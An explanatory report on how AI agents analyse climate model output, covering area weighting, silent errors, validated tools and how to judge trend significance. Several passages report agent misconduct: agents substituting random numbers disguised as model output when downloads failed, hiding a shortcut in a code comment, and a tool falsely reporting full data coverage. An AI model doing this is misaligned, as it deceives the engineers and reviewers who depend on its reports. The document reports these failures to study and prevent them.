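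The 97.6 percent probably overstates how well the models perform. When a textbook gave no answer, three frontier models had to agree on one before people checked it, which favors problems that such models can solve. The strongest models' remaining errors were mostly in judgment, such as using a standard method when the problem's conditions ruled it out.

Textbook problems also state every number the solver needs, but simulation output is far too large for a prompt, so a program is the only practical way to answer the engineer's question. Even then, the program may not use numbers from the archive. Kuznetsov and colleagues found that when a download failed, some agents filled variables with random numbers and named them like model output. Their software now scans each program for this kind of substitution and blocks any program that contains it.

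### Averaging over a grid

Code that runs without errors can still compute the wrong thing, and averages over a map are a common example. On a regular latitude-longitude grid, every row has the same number of boxes, but rows near the poles are much shorter, so their boxes are narrower. The area of a box is roughly proportional to the cosine of its latitude, so a box at 60 degrees is about half the size of one at the equator. A plain average counts every box equally, which gives the polar regions too much weight.

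Suppose a model projects warming for different latitude bands in the Northern Hemisphere. Each band's share of the hemisphere's area is the difference between the sines of its two boundary latitudes.

| Latitude | Share of boxes | Share of area | Warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30° | 33.3% | 50.0% | 1.0 |
| 30 to 60° | 33.3% | 36.6% | 1.5 |
| 60 to 90° | 33.3% | 13.4% | 3.5 |

The plain average is (1.0 + 1.5 + 3.5) / 3 = 2.0 degrees. With area weights, it is 0.500 × 1.0 + 0.366 × 1.5 + 0.134 × 3.5, or about 1.5 degrees. Both programs run and give reasonable-looking results, but the plain average is a third too high because the far north fills a third of the boxes and less than a seventh of the area.

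The error shrinks for smaller regions. If summer rainfall drops by 10 millimeters in a row of boxes at 40 degrees north and by 30 millimeters in a row at 50 degrees, the plain average is a loss of 20 millimeters and the weighted average is a loss of about 19. Nobody would notice the difference from the result. The rainfall figure for a town inside a single box needs no weighting.

The cosine rule is also unreliable for ocean models that use irregular meshes, where the size of a box has little to do with its latitude. Modelers therefore publish the true areas in a separate file. In one session that Kuznetsov and colleagues audited, an agent found this file but used cosines anyway. The result was acceptable only because the shape of the mesh happened to keep the error small.

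In another session, an agent needed a land mask, a map of which grid boxes count as land, for a reanalysis. It used the mask from one of the climate models it was comparing, which distorted the reference values along complicated coastlines. The agent noted the shortcut in a code comment, where only someone reading the code would see it.

Code can produce wrong results when the data are mislabeled. One model's rainfall files state a unit that does not match their numbers. The group's code corrects for this with a conversion somebody worked out by hand, and older versions contain two other interpretations that contradict each other. An agent that writes new code will probably assume the stated unit is correct.

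### From lookups to weather reports

In *Zephyrus*, Varambally, Fisher and colleagues (2025) tested how well an agent can answer weather questions by running code. The agent writes Python programs that can call a reanalysis archive, a place finder, a forecasting model, a simple climate simulator and a table of past averages and extremes. The place finder supplies ready-made area weights for regions. A server runs each program and returns the output or the error message.

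The benchmark has 2,230 questions of 49 types. For most types, people wrote a template with blanks for the place, variable and dates, and the right answer came from a program that people had written or checked. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered the questions both with the tools and from text alone, without access to the data.

The tools raised the share of correct answers by 28 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model and the design of the agent. GPT-5-Mini had the largest gain, from 17 to 61.2 percent. But the results fell steeply with difficulty:

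| Difficulty | Questions | Typical tasks | Correct answers, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 793 | Look up a value, find a maximum | 76.2–90.9% |
| Medium | 472 | Forecast a value, run a longer analysis | 49.3–63.5% |
| Hard | 965 | Detect extreme events, write a weather report | 14.2–37.7% |

Forecasting errors, as well as bad computation, may have contributed to the fall. Some of the harder questions depend on a forecast, so an agent can do everything right and still answer incorrectly because the forecasting model was wrong.

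One version of the agent wrote a complete program and reported its output. Another worked in steps, looked at each result and could revise its approach. The stepwise version did 0.8 to 2.7 points better with the OpenAI models, but worse with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-30B. Letting an agent inspect its own results therefore does not reliably correct wrong ones.

Written weather reports were the weakest point. To score them, Varambally and colleagues had a language model split the agent's report and an expert's report into separate claims. The model then judged whether the expert's report supported each of the agent's claims, refuted it or did neither, and made the same comparison in the other direction. Two numbers come out of this:

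- Precision is the share of the agent's claims that the expert's report supports, ignoring claims on which it is neutral.
- Recall is the share of the expert's claims that the agent's report supports.

The discussion score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low if either precision or recall is low. The actual calculation uses the probabilities behind each judgment instead of whole counts. The best agent, the stepwise version with GPT-5.2, scored 0.27 out of 1.

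The score combines precision and recall, so it doesn't show that 73 percent of the statements were false. Suppose a report makes ten claims, and the expert's report supports four, refutes one and does not address five. Its precision is 4/5, or 0.8. If it covers only three of the expert's twenty points, its recall is 0.15 and its score is 0.25. That low score results far more from omissions than from errors. The score can also be too high, because it doesn't penalize invented claims about subjects missing from the expert's report.

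The same agent averaged 0.43 on reports about the continental United States. Every model failed completely on global climate outlooks for the next three months. Explaining a weather pattern is evidently a very different task from looking up a temperature, even with the same data and tools.

### Free code against validated tools

If agents keep making the same methodological mistakes, one solution is to stop letting them choose the method. *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* (Zhou, Qian and Leung, 2026), an April preprint, compares this approach with letting agents program freely.

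The tasks used five years of output from the land and river parts of a US climate model called E3SM. The simplest task took three steps and summarized the flow of six rivers, including the Amazon and the Danube. The longest took 23 steps and compared the water cycle of six river basins with observations. Six language models attempted each of the seven tasks four times under each of two conditions, for 168 runs per condition.

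In the free condition, a model received the task along with file locations, variable names and a description of the grid, and wrote a complete Python program. In the other condition, it received a catalogue of 24 tools that experts had checked. It could choose tools, set their options and connect them in a plan, but couldn't change how they worked. A typical plan was about 15 lines long and ran hundreds or thousands of lines of tested code. Before running a plan, the software checked that its steps matched the catalogue.

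Zhou and colleagues counted a run as a success only if its final numbers exactly matched a reference result. They then sent every crashed run back to the same model with the error message for repair, up to three times.

| Outcome (of 168 runs) | Free code | Tools | Free code after repair | Tools after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 9 | 137 | 15 | 143 |
| Silent error | 27 | 8 | 66 | 8 |
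| Obviously wrong | 21 | 0 | 37 | 3 |
| Crash | 111 | 23 | 50 | 14 |

First-attempt success rose from 5 percent with free-form code to 82 percent with tools. With tools, the three strongest models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6) succeeded in 83 of 84 runs, and the remaining run crashed visibly.

One of GPT-5's free programs made a silent error. It drew a polished chart of rainfall, evaporation and runoff, with values within 1 to 2 percent of the reference. But it weighted each grid box by its total area instead of its land area. This lowered the averages, because coastal boxes include sea, where the land model's values are close to zero.

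Repair made the free programs more dangerous because it often replaced a crash with a silent error. Of the 61 crashed programs that ran after repair, 39 produced silent errors and only 6 gave the right answer. The three strongest models accounted for 26 of the 39 silent errors. An error message shows why the program stopped, so the model fixes that fault and leaves any mistake in the method.

Different models also made the same mistakes. In the simplest task, five of the six models averaged the daily river flow by month before looking for extremes, which hides the worst days of a flood. In another task, several models converted the simulated evaporation from millimeters per second to millimeters per day but forgot to convert the observations. Asking a second model to repeat the analysis would be a weak check on these errors, because it may well make the same ones.

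The tools removed mistakes in units and weighting because the models no longer handled either. The eight remaining silent errors were all in the options chosen by o4-mini, a small model. It repeatedly treated "1985–1989" as the two years 1985 and 1989, so the tools analyzed only those two years.

### What seven tasks can show

The trial is small, and its design favors the tools in several ways. Zhou and colleagues built the tools, chose the tasks and prepared the reference results, apparently by running the same tools. A program written without the tools that used a different but defensible method, such as another way of matching two grids, would count as a silent error.

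This cannot explain the whole gap. On the first attempt, 132 of the 168 free programs crashed or gave obviously wrong output, and these would also fail under more lenient grading. Even if every silent error were a valid alternative, free code would have succeeded in 36 runs, or 21 percent, compared with 82 percent for the tools.

A more serious limitation is that the models had to write an entire program without first opening the data. In ordinary use, an agent can print part of a file, notice an unusual calendar and adjust its code. Many of the crashes came from details like this. After repair, the most generous count for free code is 81 of 168, or 48 percent. An agent that could explore the files might do better, and a scientist supervising it could also correct the method.

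The 168 runs are also not independent, because they repeat 42 combinations of model and task four times each, and all the tasks are about land and rivers. The trial gives good evidence that tested tools prevent the mistakes they were designed to rule out, and that repairing crashes can turn visible failures into hidden ones, but it gives little basis for expecting 82 percent in other settings.

Nguyen and colleagues found low scores even with ready-made tools, which is a reason to doubt that expectation. Their tasks were much longer than those in the river trial, where most tasks took six steps or fewer and the tools averaged fewer than four options each. A tool can compute an average correctly but over the wrong region, and the chance of a wrong setting grows with every step.

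The catalogue also needs testing. During development, one tool offered several evaporation datasets without giving the name of the variable inside each file, and every model guessed wrong. Listing a single dataset with its variable name fixed the problem for all of them.

### The same failure in astrophysics

These errors also occur outside climate data. *Plausible but Wrong* (Rawat and Flek, 2026) tested CMBAgent, an agent for research on the early universe. Fourteen of the 18 tasks involved CAMB, an established program that calculates the patterns expected in the radiation left over from the Big Bang. The agent had to choose CAMB's settings and process its output.

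The agent scored 0.85 out of 1 with access to CAMB's documentation and 0.15 without it. The score is the accuracy of the settings multiplied by the accuracy of the resulting curve. In about 47 percent of the runs without documentation, the program ran with mostly correct settings but produced a wrong curve. CAMB itself was sound throughout, so a trusted program is not enough without the information needed to use it correctly.

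Documentation helped only with what it covered. In one task, most runs omitted an option that controls output scaling, which made the results wrong by a factor of about 100,000. The documentation did not explain which convention the task needed.

The other four tasks were open research problems, and the agent showed a different weakness there, failing in all four to properly flag problems with its results. In one, it had to estimate how fast the universe is expanding from a set of exploding stars. The rate cannot be determined from those data without an independent measure of distance. The agent assumed a rate between 50 and 90, got an estimate that merely reflected this range, and reported it as a measurement. In another, its estimates of a galaxy's mass differed by a factor of almost a thousand from run to run.

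The main results came from GPT-4o-mini, which was already old in 2026, with at most five runs per research problem. Current models would surely score higher. The difference between the two conditions is more useful than the scores themselves, because both conditions used the same model and differed only in the documentation.

### Checking an analysis while it runs

A fixed catalogue cannot cover every question, so another approach lets the agent write its own analysis but checks each step. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, September 2026) describes one such system, RADAR.

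An ordinary agent may submit one long program, and software can check little more than whether it crashes. RADAR makes the agent work in declared steps, such as loading a table, inspecting a column or running a query, and name the inputs and settings for each step. RADAR records what each step returned, including column names and the number of rows, and compares later steps with these records.

Suppose an agent tries to place two top-five rankings side by side without specifying how to pair the rows. The computer will pair every row in one ranking with every row in the other and return a tidy table of 25 rows, most of them meaningless. RADAR stops the step before it runs and requires a pairing rule. In the paper's example, the agent then pairs the entries by rank.

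Another check catches filters for values that are not in the data. If a country column contains only "USA" and "Canada", a filter for "United States" will match nothing. RADAR rejects the filter and returns the available values, but only if it already has a complete list of them. A preview of the first few rows is not enough, because the value might appear further down. The same check could help an agent that filters a climate table for "SSP2-4.5" when the table uses the code "ssp245".

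Some results are suspicious but could be right. For example, a query that returns no rows may contain a spelling mistake, or the data may contain no matching rows. In such cases, RADAR reports the information it has about the values involved and leaves the decision to the agent.

Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with DS-STAR, an agent that already has a language model check its work repeatedly. Both ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Over 1,054 data-analysis tasks, RADAR made 289 silent errors, 29 percent fewer than DS-STAR's 405. It also left fewer tasks unanswered (24 compared with 84), so it did not reduce errors by answering less often.

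Among delivered answers, mistakes in combining or reshaping tables fell from 12.4 to 3.7 percent, while mistakes in choosing the right data, such as the wrong period or group, fell only from 17.6 to 15.6 percent. Software can detect that a table has grown from 5 rows to 25 much more easily than it can detect that the question was about another decade.

Part of the improvement came from RADAR's initial exploration of files, when it notes where each piece of information came from and how much of the file it has read. Silent errors rose to 409 without this step and to 377 without the checks during the analysis.

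More than a quarter of the tasks still ended in a silent error. That count includes only answers that scored zero, so it misses errors in partly correct answers. The tasks came mostly from general data analysis. None of the paper's checks would catch the mistake of taking a plain average over a latitude-longitude grid, because nothing in the table contradicts the result and detecting the mistake requires a rule about maps.

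CMIP-Forge, the climate agent from Pantiukhin and colleagues, writes its own code, but a program inspects the code before it runs. The agent also has tested functions for steps that often go wrong. One averages over a map using the correct areas and a matching land mask, and another handles winters, which begin in one calendar year and end in the next. The agent can still design the analysis itself. No one has measured how this approach affects the rate of silent errors.

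### What newer models change

Stronger models write better analyses. *Argo-Bench* (2026), an October test of long business data-analysis tasks, ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first overall, 8 to 10 points ahead of the next three models, which included GPT-6 Astra. Letting the model reason for longer also helped. Opus 5.5 gained 17 points between the low and medium reasoning settings, but only 5.9 and 4.0 points from the next two steps up.

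A long record of work is poor evidence that an answer is right. Gemini 3.8 Flash made about 200 model calls per task and Muse Spark 1.3 about 250, compared with 82 for Opus 5.5, but neither scored higher.

Two tests from September show that programs still fail silently. In *CausalVerify* (2026), language models wrote programs to estimate causal effects from data. Of the programs that ran, 27.2 percent gave an answer that was off by more than 10 percent. In about half of these cases (14.1 percent of the programs that ran), the error was larger than the correct value.

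*OSWorld-Science* (2026), a test of agents that operate scientific software, describes a subtler case. An agent ran a simulation and exported the results, but the export dropped some digits. The agent checked the file's row count and layout, which were fine. It also calculated a flow speed that could have revealed the problem, but never checked it against the eight significant figures the task required.

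None of these tests compares free code with validated tools on climate data, so it is unclear how much of the gap in the river trial would remain with the latest models. Agents that explore files well should crash less often. It is harder to predict whether they would also account for the land fraction of a coastal box, since GPT-5 left it out despite having the necessary information.

### When to use which

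Fixed tools suit questions that many people ask. People in many towns ask about summer rainfall, heavy downpours and hot days, and an expert can test each calculation once for all of them. The same plan run on the same data will also give the same result next year, which matters if the engineer has to justify the size of a drain.

The main weakness of validated tools is their limited scope. Zhou and colleagues warn that some models will build a plan from the available tools even if none of them fits the question. An engineer who asks about soil moisture might get a correctly computed answer about rainfall. A good catalogue must therefore let the agent reply that no suitable tool exists.

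Fixed code also needs checking. ClimSight's longitude error, for example, remained in fixed code for more than a year. A tool that was correct when experts tested it can also become wrong when a new version of the climate model changes a name or a unit. Zhou and colleagues recommend tying tools to particular model versions and regularly rerunning them on cases with known answers.

Letting the agent write its own code is worth the risks when the question is new. Suppose the engineer wants to know how often a wet week follows a month dry enough to harden the soil, because rain runs off hard ground into the drains. A catalogue of tested tools probably won't include that calculation. The agent can still use tested tools to load the rainfall data and select the right period, and write new code only to analyze the sequence of dry and wet spells. A reviewer then has a few dozen lines to check instead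 of several hundred.

If people keep asking the question, an expert can turn those lines into a new tool. In the river trial's software, adding an existing script to the catalogue takes about 10 to 15 lines of description, plus tests. The agent should tell the first engineer that this part of the calculation was new and that nobody had checked it yet.

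## Telling a real trend or difference from noise and bias

Suppose the agent has opened the right rainfall record for the town, averaged each summer correctly and fitted a straight line to 30 years of these averages. The line falls by 18 millimeters per decade, and the town averages about 160 millimeters of rain per summer. The agent reports "a clear drying trend".

An agent can calculate a trend correctly and still be wrong to report it as real, because a line fitted to 30 random numbers also slopes up or down. The false trend may come from a short record or one that starts in an unusual year, from using a single member of an ensemble, or from comparing two datasets that differ in more than their dates. The agent may also have relied mostly on its general knowledge of climate change rather than the data.

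### The slope and its margin of error

The usual way to fit a line, least squares, makes the total of the squared vertical distances between the line and the data points as small as possible. If x is the rainfall in year t, and x̄ and t̄ are the averages, the slope is

b = Σ(t − t̄)(x − x̄) / Σ(t − t̄)²

Santer, Wigley and colleagues (2000), in *Statistical significance of trends and trend differences*, explain how to judge whether such a slope differs from zero. They first measure the scatter s of the n data points around the line, using each point's distance e from it:

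s² = Σe² / (n − 2)

The standard error, which is how far the slope would typically stray by chance, is then

standard error = s / √Σ(t − t̄)²

If the slope is more than about two standard errors from zero, chance alone would rarely produce it.

Suppose the town's summers scatter around the line by 40 millimeters. For 30 years, Σ(t − t̄)² is 2,247.5, so the standard error of the slope is 40 / √2,247.5, or 0.84 millimeters per year (8.4 per decade). The slope of −18 millimeters per decade is 2.1 standard errors from zero, and its 95 percent range runs from −35 to −1, so the agent seems to have found a trend.

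But this calculation treats every summer as independent evidence. In reality, a dry year often follows another dry year, because soils and oceans carry conditions over. Let r be the correlation between one year's distance from the line and the next year's. Santer and colleagues replace n with a smaller, effective number of years:

effective n = n(1 − r) / (1 + r)

With r = 0.3, the 30 years are equivalent to 30 × 0.7 / 1.3, or about 16, independent years. Using 16 instead of 30 in the formula for s² raises the standard error to 11.9 millimeters per decade. The slope is then 1.5 standard errors from zero and its range is −43 to +7, so the record is compatible with no trend.

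The correction can change the result on real data too. Santer and colleagues examined atmospheric temperatures from 1979 to 1993, in which 60 seasonal averages held only as much information as 5 to 15 independent ones. In the lower stratosphere, the layer above most weather, the uncorrected test found a significant trend in all but one of the datasets. After the correction, the trend was significant in only one. The cooling was probably real, since weather balloons recorded it over a longer period, but 15 years with two large volcanic eruptions were too few to establish it. In simulations, even the corrected test finds trends somewhat more often than it should.

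### Short records and convenient start years

The standard error shrinks quickly as the record gets longer, because a longer record has more points and spreads them further from the middle. Doubling the length cuts the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.8, according to Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research. Before the correction for similar neighbors, the town's standard error is 8.4 millimeters per decade with 30 years of data, 24 with 15 years and 44 with 10. Rainfall in a ten-year record could easily rise or fall by 40 millimeters per decade, a quarter of the town's summer rain, without any change in the climate.

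A few more years of data can reverse a short trend. In a satellite record of the lower atmosphere, temperatures fell by 0.054 degrees Celsius per decade from 1979 to 1993. When Santer and colleagues added the next five years, which ended with the strong El Niño of 1998, the trend became a warming of 0.061 degrees per decade. Neither trend was statistically significant, with corrected margins of error of 0.304 and 0.229 degrees per decade. An agent that reported only the slopes could have announced global cooling from the shorter record and global warming from the longer one.

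An agent may have no indication that its record is short. In one incident that Kuznetsov and colleagues found in their own systems, a tool was asked for data from a period ending in the future and returned only the years that existed, but reported success and full coverage. It also stored the short file under the full range of dates, so later requests would get the same truncated record.

The first and last years have the most influence on a slope. Suppose the town's rainfall has no trend, but the first summer happens to be 100 millimeters wetter than usual. In a ten-year record, that summer produces a decline of 55 millimeters per decade, and the decline disappears if the record starts a year later. In a 30-year record, the same summer produces a decline of about 6 millimeters per decade.

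The best-known dispute of this kind concerns whether global warming paused after 1998, an exceptionally hot year. Mudelsee (2019), in a review of trend methods, calls error bars indispensable for answering such questions. But they are not sufficient, because the standard error is valid only if nobody picked the start year for its result. If an agent tries twenty start years and reports the steepest slope, passing the usual threshold of two standard errors is only weak evidence of a trend.

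### One run or many

A long record from a single run can still mislead. The correction for similarity between neighboring values accounts for swings that last a few years, but oceans also vary over decades, and a slow swing can look like a steady trend for 30 years. In a single run, such a swing is hard to tell apart from the effect of greenhouse gases.

A large ensemble from one model can separate a forced trend from chance variation. Averaging the ensemble's members isolates the forced trend, as Ault notes, and the spread among them shows how much chance can add to that trend or subtract from it.

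Suppose a modeling center makes 50 runs and calculates the town's 30-year rainfall trend in each. The average is −6 millimeters per decade and the standard deviation is 12. If the trends follow a bell curve, rainfall increases in about 15 of the 50 runs and falls by at least 18 millimeters per decade in about 8. An agent that read only one run could therefore report an increase in rainfall, or a decline at least three times as large as the forced trend.

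The average of 50 runs is much more certain than any single run. Its standard error is 12 / √50, or 1.7, so the model's forced trend lies between about −9 and −3 millimeters per decade. Greenhouse gases do make summers drier in this model. If the model is right, about a third of the observed decline of 18 millimeters per decade was forced and the rest was chance.

The town, however, will experience only one course of events. Its own trend over a 30-year period could be anywhere from about −30 to +18 (the average plus or minus two standard deviations). An agent that gives the engineer only "6 millimeters per decade, plus or minus 3" describes the forced trend correctly but badly understates what the drains may have to handle. More runs would narrow the range for the forced trend but not for the town's own trend.

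### Subtracting one dataset from another

A change is a difference between two periods, so the agent needs data for both. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe a program that took future data from climate models and past data from a reanalysis, subtracted one from the other, and presented the result as climate change.

Invented temperatures for the town show what goes wrong:

- Reanalysis, past: 15.0 degrees
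- Model, past: 16.2 degrees
- Model, future: 18.0 degrees

The valid calculation subtracts the model's own past temperature from its future one, which gives 18.0 − 16.2 = 1.8 degrees of warming. The program subtracts the observed past temperature instead, which gives 18.0 − 15.0 = 3.0 degrees. The extra 1.2 degrees is the model's bias, or how much too warm it was in the past. If the model projected no warming, the program would still report 1.2 degrees.

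In the real incident, the error added spurious warming and accounted for most of the region's apparent drying. Statistical tests offer little protection against this kind of error. If every run of a model is 1.2 degrees too warm, averaging more runs shrinks the margin of error but leaves the bias in place, so the false change looks more convincing. An outside reviewer caught the mistake. Both datasets were correct and well documented, but their files contained no warning against it, although any climate textbook would have.

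The engineer may still want an actual temperature for the 2050s. The agent can add the model's projected warming to the reanalysis temperature, which gives 15.0 + 1.8 = 16.8 degrees. The agent should mention that this assumes the model's bias won't change as the climate warms.

Another agent made a subtler error when it ranked climate models, to decide which to trust, by how well each simulated year matched the same year in the reanalysis. El Niños in a free-running climate model need not fall in the same years as real ones, such as 1998, so the ranking penalized models for the timing of random variations. After a review step, the agent compared distributions instead, such as how often hot summers occur.

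### A drought frequency printed to three decimals

A result can also be too precise for the data behind it. In another incident, an agent reported that a region would have 0.30 droughts per year and printed the figure to three decimals. The figure came from one run of each of three climate models, and the agent had used monthly averages over a large box without correcting for bias.

Drought frequency was identical under both emission scenarios, and the drying was slightly stronger under the one with lower emissions. Kuznetsov and colleagues took this as a sign that the metric was mostly noise. Lower emissions can in principle dry a region more, but three runs are far too few to show it. The identical frequencies also don't show that emissions have no effect on drought, because the ensemble was probably too small to detect one.

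If each run covered 20 years, the three runs would contain 18 droughts in 60 years. One more or one fewer drought would change the frequency by 0.017 per year, so the third decimal would be meaningless. If droughts occur independently, chance alone gives a 95 percent range of about 0.18 to 0.47 per year, and differences between the models would widen it. "Roughly two to five droughts per decade" would have been a defensible answer.

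The reviewers' remedy was to attach the same label to every projected number, stating that it came from three models with single runs, averaged over a box, without bias correction. This label helps a specialist, but the engineer would probably find the rounded range more useful.

### The IPCC's tests for a robust change

Most agents work with multi-model ensembles, which often have only one run per model. The IPCC's *AR6 WGI Atlas*, the chapter on regional climate in its 2021 report, gives two ways to mark on a map where such an ensemble shows a dependable change.

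The simple test requires only that at least 80 percent of the models agree on whether the variable increases or decreases. In the ten-model rainfall example, seven models project less rain, so agreement is 70 percent and the change fails the test. An IPCC map would mark the town with diagonal lines.

The cutoff is a convention, and the IPCC has changed it between reports. Its 2013 report required 90 percent for a robust change, while two special reports in 2018 and 2019 accepted 66 percent, which the town's rainfall would have met. For its 2021 report, the IPCC rejected 90 percent as too strict for rainfall and dropped 66 percent to avoid "communicating weak confidence".

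If ten independent models had no forced change, each would be equally likely to show an increase or a decrease. Seven or more would then agree on a direction about 34 percent of the time, and eight or more about 11 percent of the time. With 30 models, at least 80 percent would agree by chance only once or twice in a thousand cases. Passing the test with ten models is therefore fairly weak evidence of a forced change, and weaker still if some of the models share code.

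The advanced test adds a requirement about size. At least 66 percent of the models must show a change larger than a threshold based on internal variability, which the IPCC defines as

γ = √2 × 1.645 × σ₂₀

Here σ₂₀ is the standard deviation of 20-year averages in a simulation without human influence. The factor √2 is there because a change is the difference between two such averages, and 1.645 corresponds to 90 percent confidence. If no such simulation is available, modelers can estimate the threshold from the standard deviation of single years, σ₁:

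γ = √(2/20) × 1.645 × σ₁

The two requirements sort every place on the map into one of three categories:

| Models with a change above γ | Models agreeing on direction | Category |
|---|---|---|
| At least 66% | At least 80% | Robust signal |
| Less than 66% | Any share | No change or no robust signal |
| At least 66% | Less than 80% | Conflicting signals |

The town's summer rainfall varies by 40 millimeters around an average of 160, so σ₁ is 25 percent and γ is about 13 percent. (The IPCC compares each model with its own variability, but this example uses one value for all of them.) Only the three driest models, at −28, −21 and −17 percent, project changes larger than γ, so the town falls into the second category. An agent that wrote "the models conflict" would be describing the third category, in which most models project large changes but in different directions.

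A place with "no robust signal" may still see a change. The IPCC warns that a test on single grid boxes can miss a change that is clear over a larger area, where local fluctuations partly cancel out. Only about 10 percent of weather stations show a significant trend in the heaviest day of rain each year, yet the IPCC judges it likely that such rain has intensified over the world's land as a whole. If the town's own result is unclear, an agent could also test the surrounding region and report both results.

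### How often models mistake noise for a relationship

*Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, July 2026) measured several kinds of reasoning error by giving 15 language models questions about scientific datasets. Most of the datasets were synthetic, so the researchers knew which relationships were real and which columns were distractions. For each wrong answer, they recorded the first mistake in the model's reasoning.

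In a relationship error, the model is wrong about whether two variables are connected, or about the direction, strength or structure of the connection. In exploratory tasks, which ask a model to look for patterns, these errors occurred in 29.9 percent of the cases where they were possible. Shi and colleagues say that models in these tasks "mistake noise for signal". The rate was 32.1 percent in tasks about underlying mechanisms and 27.0 percent across all tasks about the environment. In tasks that required a statistical inference, another 10.2 percent of answers went wrong only at the conclusion, mostly because the model misjudged significance.

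These rates also count cases where a model missed a real connection or got its strength wrong, so they don't measure false trends alone. The tested models ranged from GPT-5.4 to small ones that failed at almost everything. They answered directly from a prompt, while an agent could have run a statistical test. Current agents would probably do better.

GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the test, answered 95 percent of open questions correctly when it only had to describe the data, but 54 percent when it had to find patterns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the wrong method less often than several other strong models but made more relationship errors. This is partly because the test counts only the first mistake, so a model that gets past the early steps has more chances to fail at a later one.

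The study also found that, on real datasets, models scored higher on questions about mechanisms, which Shi and colleagues attribute to familiar variable names. A model given columns for soil moisture and rainfall can often guess the relationship without using the numbers. That guess fails when the data depart from the textbook pattern, as in a town whose summers are getting wetter while the region dries.

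In the extreme case, no data support the claim. *ConDABench* (2025), a test of data-analysis models, gives the example of a model that cites a 15 percent rise in sales for a year the dataset may not cover. An agent can end up in this position by retrieving data without analyzing it. Kuznetsov and colleagues saw one of their agents, running on a cheap model, retrieve the same temperature field five times and calculate nothing from it. Their software now fails any run in which an agent has retrieved data three or more times without calculating any statistics.

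### Tests to run before writing "trend"

Asking an agent to be careful is unlikely to be enough, since it may sincerely describe the first slope it finds as clear. A developer can instead make the word "trend" conditional on a set of tests, one for each way of going wrong:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that blocks the word |
|---|---|---|
| Short period | Calculate the slope with the corrected standard error | The 95 percent range includes zero |
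| Chosen start year | Move the start by up to five years in each direction | The slope changes sign or loses its significance |
| Single member | Repeat the calculation for every available member | There is only one member, or fewer than 80 percent agree on direction |
| Unlike datasets | Compare the sources of the two periods | The past and future come from different models or kinds of data |
| General knowledge | Give the agent the same values with the years shuffled | The agent still reports the trend |

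The third test applies only to projections, because observations record only one course of events. An agent may describe a significant trend in observations, but it needs more evidence before attributing the trend to greenhouse gases. The last test is too slow to run on every answer, so it would suit occasional audits better.

Comparing sources requires labels that a program can read. Kuznetsov and colleagues sketch a machine-readable contract for datasets, in which a model's entry would list comparison with observations as allowed by distribution but not year by year, and comparison with a reanalysis as biased. Software could use such an entry to stop the subtraction that turned 1.8 degrees into 3.0.

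xclim, an open-source library for climate analysis, already implements some of the other tests. Its functions count how many members changed and how many agree on direction, then assign one of three labels using the IPCC's cutoffs of 66 and 80 percent. According to its documentation, the past and future data must have identical members, which rules out using a reanalysis for the past.

But an agent that omits a test for the size of the change can get a misleading label from the library, which then counts every member as having changed. For the ten rainfall values, the library would return "Conflicting signal" without a size test and "No change or no signal" with a threshold of 13 percent. If just one of the three wetter models had come out slightly dry, agreement would have reached 80 percent, and the library would have returned "Robust signal" without a size test. An institution that offers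 this tool to agents should therefore fix the size test in advance.

Agents can also choose an unsuitable test. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (2026) uses a marking scheme that covers this error and unsupported assumptions, such as assuming that a series has constant statistical properties over time. A test that treats all 30 summers as independent would make the town's false trend appear real, so the tool should apply the correction for similarity between neighboring summers by default.

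Strict tests will also miss some real trends. If the town's forced trend is −6 millimeters per decade, as in the 50-run example, its rainfall record would need to be about 75 years long to distinguish the slope from noise. The drains may need replacing before then. If the 30-year record fails the test, the agent shouldn't tell the engineer that there is no trend. It can say that rainfall fell by 18 millimeters per decade over those years, that chance could explain a fall of this size, and that it would take a much longer record or a large ensemble to tell whether the trend is real.

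## Choosing which findings to report

By now the engineer's agent may have hundreds of correct results. They show changes in total rain and in rain on the heaviest day, for ten models, two scenarios, four seasons and several neighboring towns. The answer has room for perhaps three. The agent's choice of which results to report can mislead the engineer even if every number is right.

### How true statements mislead

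*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a catalogue of slanted reporting, cites a conservative German newspaper's article about a poll on the public broadcaster ARD. The article reported that only half of the respondents found ARD politically balanced, while 22 percent thought it leaned left. Both figures were correct, but the article left out the 19 percent who thought it leaned right. A reader would conclude that ARD's critics saw it as left-wing, when they were split almost evenly.

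This is cherry-picking, which means presenting the results that support one conclusion and omitting available results that contradict it. Simulation output offers many opportunities for it. The sentences below could all be true of the engineer's town at once.

| What the agent selects | Sentence in the answer | Omitted result |
|---|---|---|
| Region | "Summer rain decreases by 15 percent in the hills nearby." | The figure for the town itself is 8 percent. |
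| Member | "One climate model projects 28 percent less rain." | Three of the ten models project more. |
| Scenario | "Summer rain decreases by 14 percent by the 2050s." | That assumes high emissions. With moderate emissions, it is 8 percent. |
| Period | "Summers have become drier since 1998." | 1998 was very wet, and there is no decline from 1990. |
| Outcome | "The town will get less summer rain." | The heaviest downpours get stronger. |

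The last omission could do the most damage, because a storm drain has to carry the heaviest downpour, not the seasonal total. An engineer who read only that summers would be drier might build the drain too small.

A checker that tests each sentence against the data would pass all five. To find the fault, it would also have to check the results the agent did not report.

### A thousand comparisons of pure noise

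An agent that looks through enough results and reports the most striking one will often pick one that arose by chance, even if nobody intends this.

Suppose the agent compares past and future rainfall in 50 districts, for 4 seasons and 5 measures such as total rain and number of dry days. That makes 1,000 comparisons. If nothing changes anywhere, a test at the 5 percent level will still flag 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 "significant" changes on average. Even with only 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.

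The most extreme of 1,000 independent noise results will usually lie more than three standard errors from zero, which would be strong evidence if the agent had tested nothing else. False alarms also tend to cluster because neighboring districts share their weather. The expected number of false alarms is still 50, but ten adjoining districts may turn up together and look like a regional pattern.

The oldest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons and a significance level of 0.05, a result would need a p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect) below 0.00005. Many real changes would fail this test. The correction also works only if the agent counts every comparison it looked at, including those it didn't report.

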